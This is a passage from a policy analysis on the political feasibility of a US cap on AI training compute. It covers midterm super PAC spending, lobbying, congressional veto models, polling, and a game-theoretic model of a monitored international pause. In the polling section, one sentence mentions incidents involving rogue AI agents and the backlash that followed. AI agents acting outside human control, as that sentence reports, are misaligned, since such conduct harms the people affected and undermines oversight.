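The campaigns also didn't ask voters to judge AI policy directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI-funded advertisements that never mentioned AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Hashim expects the election to transform AI policy, but thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

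The midterms may nevertheless have weakened the opposition. A super PAC can influence legislators without spending anything on their races, because many will avoid provoking a group they believe could end their careers. Fairshake built that reputation in 2024, when crypto groups spent about $40 million in Ohio and Senator Sherrod Brown lost. In 2026 they spent $64 million to keep him out, and he won. Crypto lobbyists trying to repair relations with Democrats have since met resentment, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). A House member who feared similar treatment from AI donors now has less reason to, even if Brown won because of the national wave.

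That fear could return, because Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and has promised to compete in 2028. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. The group depends on a few donors, so its strength could grow or shrink quickly.

### Influence between elections

Election spending is the most visible way companies influence legislation, but they can also lobby the winners after they take office, as Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) emphasises. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so they overstate what Meta spent on AI rules. They also leave out most of what makes lobbying useful, such as knowing whom to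 call and having engineers who can explain a technical clause.

Donations can help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the people attending were donors, and others that they were constituents. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment measured access, so it doesn't show whether the meetings changed votes.

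Political scientists disagree about how far resources determine whether lobbying succeeds. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which groups had lobbied in Washington. They found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. One reason was that rich and poor groups often worked together, so the sides didn't divide neatly by wealth. Another was that most policies hadn't changed four years later, regardless of which side had spent more. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage because they could stop a proposal at any stage, while its supporters had to get it through every one.

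*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. It found that affluent people and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens had almost none. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham and colleagues, found that when the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time.

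The two findings are compatible because Baumgartner's team measured resources and Gilens and Page measured what groups wanted. A business lobby could get its way without outspending anyone if legislators already agree with it or fear losing jobs. The aide can more safely conclude that a new restriction starts at a disadvantage even when its supporters have more money, as they did in 2026.

Companies can also shape a proposal before anyone votes on it. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Fifteen described agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss), thirteen described direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews took place before Leading the Future existed, and they record experts' opinions rather than measured effects. But if agenda-setting is as common as the experts thought,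 results from a few elections miss much of the industry's influence.

The worst outcome is usually called regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. A policy's agreement with industry isn't enough to prove capture. The Brennan Center (2025) wrote that much of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan echoed lobbyists' talking points, but officials who already favoured deregulation might have written a similar plan unprompted. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused the move.

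Capture can weaken a law after it passes. Letting an agency revise the compute threshold helps the threshold keep up with better algorithms, but it also gives companies another chance to argue for a looser limit, with fewer people watching. The bill could require the agency to publish its reasons for any change and a record of its meetings with developers. These disclosures would make capture easier to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard, though they wouldn't prevent it.

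### From committee to signature

An opponent may be able to block a bill by persuading one person who controls a step in the process, such as a committee chair, rather than most of Congress. In the House, a cap run by the Commerce Department would probably go to the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chair could decline to schedule a vote. Adding liability for developers would probably also involve the Judiciary Committee, and export controls would involve Foreign Affairs. Each addition may improve the bill but lets another chair delay it. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, though members are often reluctant to defy their own leaders.

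Democrats will take over the committee chairs when the new Congress meets in January 2027. All unfinished bills lapse then, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. This is inconvenient, but it lets them change the text and choose which committees it involves.

In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 seats. They would then need four Republican votes if none of their own members defected. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but the Senate's rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would almost certainly rule out a limit on training runs. A majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule, but doing so in 2027 would achieve little on AI because the bill would still need the president's approval.

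These obstacles also restrain the industry. In 2025 supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to put it in a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Companies that want a single national rulebook need Congress to pass a law, so they can't get everything they want by blocking bills, as many opponents of regulation can. The aide can use that to bargain, although preemption would be a large concession in exchange for a weak cap.

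Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 56 senators and the 261 House members that Hashim gave as the upper end of the likely range, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties regard as essential. Attaching the cap to such a bill would give the president more to lose from a veto, but party leaders would first have to agree to include it.

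### What a veto does to the strength of a law

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) gives a way to work out how these votes limit a bill. Suppose everyone rates the strength of laws from 0 to 10 and prefers whichever law is closest to their own ideal. If present policy is at *q* and someone's ideal is at a higher point *p*, that person will accept any new law between *q* and 2*p* − *q*. Anything stronger would be further from their ideal than present policy is.

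In this example, present policy is at 2, and the senators are ordered from those who want the strongest law to those who want the weakest. The figures are invented, and the House is left out for simplicity.

| Whose agreement is needed | Ideal strength | Strongest law they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The president, to sign | 4 | 6 |
| The 60th senator, to end debate | 5 | 8 |
| The 67th senator, to override a veto | 3.5 | 5 |

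The strongest law that can pass has a strength of 6, because the president would veto anything stronger and the Senate wouldn't override him. This is weaker than the 60th senator would accept but stronger than the president would choose. If an accident raised the president's preferred strength to 5, the limit would rise to 8. If he preferred current policy to any new law, a law could pass only by overriding his veto, and the limit would fall to 5.

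A single scale can't represent trades between parts of a bill, such as a president accepting a stricter limit in return for preemption. Presidents also bluff about what they would veto. The model is still useful for identifying the fact in dispute, which is how much regulation Trump would accept rather than have no new law.

Two forecasts for 2027 differ mainly on that question. Hashim thinks strong legislation is much more likely after the election and suspects that a bill requiring testing and approval for the most powerful models will pass in the first few months of the year. He argues that legislators will fear industry super PACs less, that companies will soften their opposition before a possible Democratic presidency, and that the defeat may lead Trump to replace his advisers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) stresses in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity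 for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, which he sees as an opportunity for a light-touch law.

Londono is right that the veto pulls bills toward the president's position, but Congress isn't limited to what the president would have written. In the example, he signs a law two points stronger than his ideal. Hashim's case depends on changes in Trump's thinking that hadn't happened when Hashim wrote. Trump's June 2026 order kept even testing voluntary, so a compulsory approval law in early 2027 would be a large reversal. A moderate testing law looks considerably more likely than Hashim's bill, and a strict compute cap looks less likely than either.

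Democrats may not be willing to wait for a president more open to AI regulation. Representative Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't leave AI rules until 2028. If enough of her colleagues agree, they may prefer a bill that Trump would sign to a stronger one that he would veto.

### What to hold fixed, and until when

For a bill meant to pass in 2027 or 2028, the aide should treat the formal rules as fixed but keep estimating what people will do under them. For example, removing the president's veto power would take a constitutional amendment, but his willingness to veto a particular bill could change in a week.

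| Obstacle | How to treat it | What should reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC opposition | Estimate it separately for each bill | A quarterly filing with large new donations, or companies uniting against the cap |
| Committee control | Fixed from January 2027 to January 2029 | A new chair, or a change that sends the bill to another committee |
| The 60-vote rule | Fixed until January 2029 | A serious move by the majority to abolish it |
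| Trump's opposition to mandatory rules | Assume it for now, and review it every few months | A grave AI incident, new advisers, or his signature on a milder law |
| The two-thirds needed to override | Treat an override as out of reach | About a dozen Republican senators publicly backing the bill |
| Lobbying of the regulator | Expect it for as long as the law lasts | Evidence that the agency has weakened the threshold without good reason |

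Each of these events is a reason to re-estimate the cap's chances, but none by itself makes it likely to pass. A dozen Republican senators might support a cap after an accident and drop it two months later, while the House was still arguing over how high to set it. The aide should therefore have a complete text, including the warrant procedure and the inspectors' budget, ready before any such event, so that drafting doesn't use up the time when the votes are available.

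## Testing public support

The president and the senators whose votes the cap needs pay attention to public opinion, so the aide will often hear that a cap is infeasible because voters don't want it or don't care. The United States holds no national referendums, which means voters can stop the cap only through what members of Congress expect them to do at the next election. Public opinion is therefore a soft constraint that works indirectly, and any single poll measures only part of it. The aide needs estimates of four quantities:

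- *Agreement*: the share of people who favour a rule when a pollster describes it.
- *Agreement at a cost*: the share who still favour it when the question names something they would give up.
- *Salience*: how much the issue affects how people vote.
- *Perceived support*: what officials believe the public wants.

The number of people who favour a rule can differ widely from the number who would let it decide their vote, and legislators may misjudge both. For example, most Americans might favour a cap while hardly any would vote against a senator who opposed it.

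### Agreement with a rule

Polls consistently find that more Americans want stricter AI regulation than want less, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 74 per cent of respondents thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little", including majorities in both parties. When The Center Square polled 2,585 registered voters on 1–4 June 2026, only 45 per cent chose "too little", while 23 per cent thought the amount of regulation was about right and 13 per cent thought there was too much.

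Sampling error can't explain that spread, since a sample of 2,585 is usually accurate to within about 2 points. The polls differed in their wording and in whether they surveyed registered voters or all adults. Nearly a fifth of The Center Square's respondents chose none of the three answers, which suggests that some of the larger majorities include people with no firm view. Even so, those who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who wanted less by more than three to one.

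Support for particular rules is also high. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a 2026 poll in which 68 per cent, including 64 per cent of Republicans, backed a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before their wide release. The pollster was the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, so a sceptical legislator may discount the figure. *The AI Safety Majority* reports the institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on preemption. Only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, and 70 per cent wanted states to keep some authority, at least until Congress acts. If these figures are roughly right, the aide's sponsor risks little with voters by refusing to override state laws.

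People are less sure who should regulate AI. Fox News found that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. In a 2025 Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release and 48 per cent wanted the government to do it. A cap that gave outside experts a role might be more popular than one that relied entirely on the Commerce Department.

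None of these questions described a limit on training compute. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs more regulation may be thinking of deepfakes or children's chatbots, and may not care how large a training run is.

### What happens when the question names a cost

In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked about support for AI rules both in general and when they would slow development. Ninety-seven per cent of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Gallup also asked them to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules, 9 per cent chose faster development, and 11 per cent were unsure. Keeping the rules had the support of 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans.

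Even when the question mentioned slower progress, 80 per cent of respondents supported rules. But 79 per cent of the same respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent gave both answers. Gallup didn't ask these people to choose between rules and an American lead, but a campaign against the cap would certainly do so.

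A poll from September 2026 came closer to forcing that choice. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of the electorate wanted the United States to slow AI down for the sake of safety, "even if that means China gets ahead of us". This is consistent with a poll TIME reported in 2024, in which large majorities of voters doubted that the United States should race China without domestic rules.

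The two polls don't show that mentioning China lowers support for a rule by 20 points, from 80% to 60%. They were more than a year apart, and slowing development is a bigger step than keeping rules. Several incidents involving rogue AI agents also occurred between the polls, and Hashim and Irwin describe a public backlash against them, so support for a slowdown might have been lower without those incidents.

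The aide could measure the effect directly with a split sample. A pollster would ask half the respondents, chosen at random, whether Congress should limit the size of AI training runs. The other half would get the same question with the words "even if Chinese companies take the lead" added. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points, small enough to detect a 20-point fall and probably a 10-point one.

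Even these questions describe drawbacks in terms that few people can picture, such as "more slowly", rather than as a sum of money. In a 2018 poll about climate change by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, more than half of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bills, but fewer than a third would pay $10. A cap could raise the price of AI services, lower the value of pension funds that hold technology shares or delay a useful drug. Support for a cap with those effects could be much lower than 60 per cent.

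### Pauses, treaties and opinion abroad

Wording also affects support for a pause. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause on some AI research, using language it tried to keep neutral, and estimated that 51 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. YouGov had tested several other versions of the question and found support of 58 to 61 per cent. The difference is fairly small, and more people supported a pause than opposed it under every wording, but both polls are now more than three years old.

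The best model for testing public support for a treaty comes from climate policy. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of imaginary climate agreements and asked which they preferred. The agreements varied at random in what they would cost households, how many countries would join and how they would punish violations, which let the researchers isolate the effect of each feature. Higher costs reduced support, and wider participation increased it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a compute cap. If voters think about AI in the same way, a cap that China also accepted would be more popular than one that bound only American companies, so a single estimate of support shouldn't be used for both.

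Surveys outside the United States also find broad agreement that AI needs rules. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70 per cent of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries thought regulation necessary. However, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones. Other governments may therefore face less public pressure for a costly restriction than the US government does. Policy in China is also much less closely tied to public opinion, so even an accurate poll there would be weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would sign an agreement.

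### How much AI matters to votes

Estimates of how much AI matters to voters vary far more than estimates of how many support regulating it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two polls from the last weeks before the midterms, and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites another by NBC News. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll by the Republican polling firm Cygnal. *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) describes a poll about the next presidential race.

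| What voters answered | Where reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI or data centres are the most important issue in deciding my vote (New York Times/Siena, open question) | Hashim and colleagues | Under 0.5% |
| AI drove my vote (Cygnal) | Mills | 1% |
| AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country (NBC News) | Reason | 3% |
| AI is the most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | Hashim and colleagues | 3% |
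| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote (NBC News exit poll) | Gage | 56% |
| It is essential or important that 2028 candidates have a plan for AI regulation and job protection | Harbath | 81% |

These results are compatible, because a voter has only one most important issue but can have any number of major factors, and will often agree that something matters when an interviewer brings it up. The exit-poll item also seems narrower than it looks in the table. Both Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as a question about AI data centres. If so, the 56 per cent includes people who were worried about their electricity bills and had no opinion about frontier models.

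An issue can also be a major factor without changing anyone's vote. According to CBS News, most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for their party. This fits Hashim's judgement that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) took a different view, noting that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning had records favourable to AI. Showing that those records hurt them would require knowing what proportion of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

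A small group of voters can still matter in a close race, because if 1 per cent of voters switch from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin moves by 2 points. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which were never among most voters' top five issues but have enough single-issue voters to swing elections. The comparison depends on whether AI's few single-issue voters would switch candidates. If nearly all would have voted the same way regardless, they affect the result only by turning out.

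Members of Congress also think about voters who aren't paying attention yet. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators try to anticipate which opinions a future opponent or a bad event could stir up. A senator who could safely ignore AI in 2026 may still worry about a 2028 advertisement that connects a vote against the cap with an accident.

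### What the data-centre votes measured

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Of those 40, Mills counts 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres, which passed, and 13 that would have supported or eased construction, which failed. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Nearly half of the 41 measures were in Ohio.

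These votes are better evidence of local opinion than a poll. Voters were making actual decisions, sometimes about a specific project, and a community that turns away a data centre may lose tax revenue. The opposition also crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

The measures are much weaker evidence of public views on governing frontier AI. Campaigners tend to put such questions on the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so the places that voted weren't a random sample of the country. The objections were mostly about electricity, water, noise and land. Candidates and outside groups had spent more than $45 million by early September on campaign advertisements that mention data centres, according to an NPR analysis carried by MPR News (2026).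 In those advertisements, both parties mostly argued about tax breaks and power bills. Supporting the measures also didn't require voters to accept less AI. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, which put a ban in its charter according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), can still use models that run in other states.

A local ban on data centres could even be popular with people who would oppose a cap, because the ban moves the data centre somewhere else, while a cap limits training wherever it happens. Conversely, someone who works in construction might want the data centre built but also want a limit on what developers train in it.

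Presenting the cap as a data-centre bill could also make it more partisan in Congress. Newsweek scored members' positions from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). The two parties' averages were close on safety and on regulation, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The aide might gain some voters with the data-centre argument but lose some of the Republican senators the bill needs.

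The backlash does show how quickly opinion on AI can move. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll that found the public evenly split on data centres. By the following March, 65 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a data centre in their community, and Gallup's figure in May was about 70 per cent. The questions weren't identical, but an aide who had treated opinion in 2025 as fixed would have been badly wrong within a year.

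### What officials believe voters want

Members of Congress act on what they think the public wants, so a proposal with enough public support can still face an obstacle if they underestimate that support. Political scientists have found large errors of this kind on issues other than AI. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) compared constituents' opinions on nine issues with estimates from 3,765 state legislators and candidates surveyed in 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans made larger errors, which exceeded 20 percentage points on some issues.

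Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) surveyed senior staff and found that they systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged it more. Lobbying can therefore also work by distorting what staff believe the public wants, without changing anyone's mind about the policy itself.

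Ordinary citizens also misjudge one another's views. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans about major climate policies. Between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported the policies, but respondents' average estimate of that support was between 37 and 43 per cent. People who wrongly think they are in a minority may be less willing to call a senator's office, so the senator may hear more from the other side.

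The closest evidence on AI comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 per cent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84 per cent. Fifty-two per cent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

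But those are the officials' own opinions, which may differ from what they think voters want. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares American legislators' estimates of public support for AI rules with actual support. The climate research can't substitute for one, because AI regulation doesn't divide the parties the way gun control does, and after the 2026 midterms some members may overestimate how much voters want it. The aide could do a rough test by asking a dozen congressional offices to guess what share of voters favour a government review of advanced models before release, and comparing the guesses with the 68 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

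If members' guesses about public support turned out to be far too low, showing them the poll might help. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators the results of a survey of their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered officials similar information in two field experiments, but many never looked at it, and it did not make officials' estimates more accurate. A short briefing before a vote on one bill seems more promising than a general report on public opinion, though two studies are limited evidence for this.

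### Misreading agreement and salience

Broad support for a policy can shrink when opponents campaign on its costs, as happened with Washington State's proposed carbon fee. In an October 2018 poll, about half of voters favoured the fee and little more than a third opposed it. Oil companies funded a campaign about what it would cost households, and in November only 43 per cent voted for it. A sponsor who relied on Gallup's 80 per cent could see support for a compute cap fall in the same way. Support among people who have been told a cap's drawbacks would be a better basis for planning. Until someone measures that, the 60 per cent who would accept China getting ahead is probably a closer estimate than the 80 per cent.

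The finding that AI drove 1 per cent of votes means that few voters would punish a member of Congress for voting either for or against the cap. A member may misread it as a sign that the public opposes the cap, or at least won't forgive a vote for it. Mills reports that Cygnal's respondents, when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

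Low salience is still an obstacle because it gives lobbyists more influence. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses get their way most often on issues that voters aren't following. Persuading some of the cap's supporters to call the offices of the four or so Republican senators whose votes it needs might help counter this, whereas weakening the cap would not.

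## Testing whether rival developers and states would defect

Even if Congress passed the cap, rivals might keep training. Defection means continuing restricted development, openly or in secret, while others hold back. Fear of defection can stop a careful company or government from restraining itself. The aide will hear this fear expressed as "China would never comply" or "if we stop, our competitors won't".

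How rivals would respond to the cap depends on what they would gain by cheating, how soon someone would notice, and what consequences they would then face. The terms of a law or agreement can affect all three.

### Why rivals race when both would rather stop

Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing, although both would do better if neither did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies it to two countries that could pause frontier AI development. In the example below, each number is what an outcome is worth to the country making the choice.

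| The country's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| Advance | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

This is a prisoners' dilemma because breakout is worth more than cooperation, cooperation more than a race, and a race more than waiting. Advancing gives a country 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Each country therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1.0 when a joint pause would have given them 2.5. Without monitoring, a promise to pause doesn't help, because a country that trusted its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own.

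Earlier work on AI races modeled how careful the racers would be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes several teams that could each move faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams, making them more hostile to one another, or letting them know more about each other's capabilities could raise the risk of disaster. Gan also cites work by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) on how uncertainty and the decisiveness of a race affect the risk. The new model instead covers whether two racers could agree to stop, and for how long.

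### How a monitored pause could hold

The payoffs come from a short calculation. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at a further 4, and the two split that control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Then:

- Cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
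- Breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

All of these inputs are assumptions, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the parts of an agreement interact than for predicting dates.

Now suppose the countries pay for monitoring. Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if one country were cheating, and let *w* be the response window, the number of months the other country has to act before the secret advance becomes decisive. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race, worth 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is no more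 than the 2.5 from complying:

(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), which is about 0.383. Gan calls that figure the breakout temptation.

The follower in the example is six months behind the leader but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, because 81 per cent of its progress at first comes from techniques that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. With a twelve-month window, deterrence requires at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032, findings a month.

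Each country must also prefer cooperating under monitoring to racing. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 for every unit of *m*, and cooperating instead of racing adds 1.5, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Their models stay as they are, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computation and reaches the leader's level in less time. In this table, the payoff is what each country has left after paying for just enough monitoring.

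| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from cooperating falls below the 1.0 from racing at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think inspections worth the cost. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be possible until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would remain that development would restart before a country that cheated could catch up.

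In this model, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time at the lowest level of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month. Monitoring at that rate would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The pause in this example could therefore restrain a rival that weighs its gains and losses, but it would offer much less protection against a reckless one.

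Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries sign, because each does best by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Monitoring therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The most doubtful assumption may be that a follower wins by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating is worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to attack or threaten.

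Beliefs about danger also affect whether a country would cheat and whether it would respond to cheating. In the example, if a country thought that advancing alone carried more than a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe, instead of 20, breakout would be worth less than cooperation, and it would have no reason to cheat on a rival that complied. But a country that greatly fears a race may also be unwilling to restart one. Gan also uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which racing ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

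### Which terms change the incentive to cheat

The date on which cooperation stops paying moves a great deal when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months instead of happening at once | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
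| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control after a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

Negotiators can write several of these changes into an agreement. They can choose cheaper methods of inspection, let each side prepare to restart, and require both to do safety research, which makes cooperating more valuable without making cheating more attractive. They could also limit new chips or data centres. In the model, the window shrinks only because the follower's computing power keeps growing, so such a limit would slow the shrinkage in a way that a cap on training runs alone would not.

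Whether a state would defect depends partly on the agreement's terms. A prediction that China would cheat on a pause is useful only if it specifies the pause's inspections, response time and length. An adviser who rejects every agreement because "China would cheat" treats as fixed something the agreement is meant to change.

Negotiators can't control some of the inputs. If two countries are nearly equal, each has little time to respond if the other cheats, and if they are exactly equal, whichever cheats first is ahead immediately. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead, six months in Gan's example, isn't decisive.

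### Whether inspections would be safe to accept

A simpler model suggests that the incentive to comply could be quite strong. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two states that could use verification features in AI chips to check each other's compliance. They assume that each state values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that cheating first would give it a 75 per cent chance of winning. They conclude that, on those assumptions, a perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10 per cent could be enough to keep both states in the agreement.

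If losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, before allowing for catastrophe, and complying is worth 1. Complying is therefore the better choice when the risk of catastrophe is above 11 per cent. If a government values winning three times as much as the present balance, the risk has to exceed 56 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much each government wants to dominate the other, which is difficult for outsiders to know.

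Aarne and Petrie also compare two ways of enforcing an agreement. One relies on verification, so a state that discovers cheating can resume its own development at once. The other builds the rules into the chips, which makes it harder for anyone to leave suddenly. They think verification would probably be more stable. If one state secretly found a way round the chips' restrictions, its rival might need a long time to remove the restrictions from its own chips, and the cheating state would build up a lead in the meantime. The exception would be a world in which breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, but they don't find that very plausible at present.

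The main objection to verification is that inspections can endanger the state being inspected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to prove compliance, but that this much transparency may expose a state to attack. They find this problem in the disputes over Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. With AI, an inspector who learned where a country's data centres were and how it protected them would also know how to sabotage them. Access to a training run might reveal methods worth stealing.

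Gan's model leaves out the security a country loses by accepting inspectors, because its monitoring cost includes only resources. Adding this loss makes cooperation harder. If each country loses 0.5 in security, the gain left to cover monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the window has to be at least 10.3 months instead of 6.9, and cooperation ends just before month 6. If the loss is above about 0.64, the agreement never starts.

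Aarne and Petrie reply that verification can be narrow. A chip could prove that a country had followed a rule while revealing little else, and the chip's owner would know what it was proving and could refuse. This would help prevent the theft of methods, but inspectors might still need to know where the chips are. An aide should therefore count what each inspection reveals among its drawbacks, along with the staff and equipment it requires.

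### When a rule binds one company

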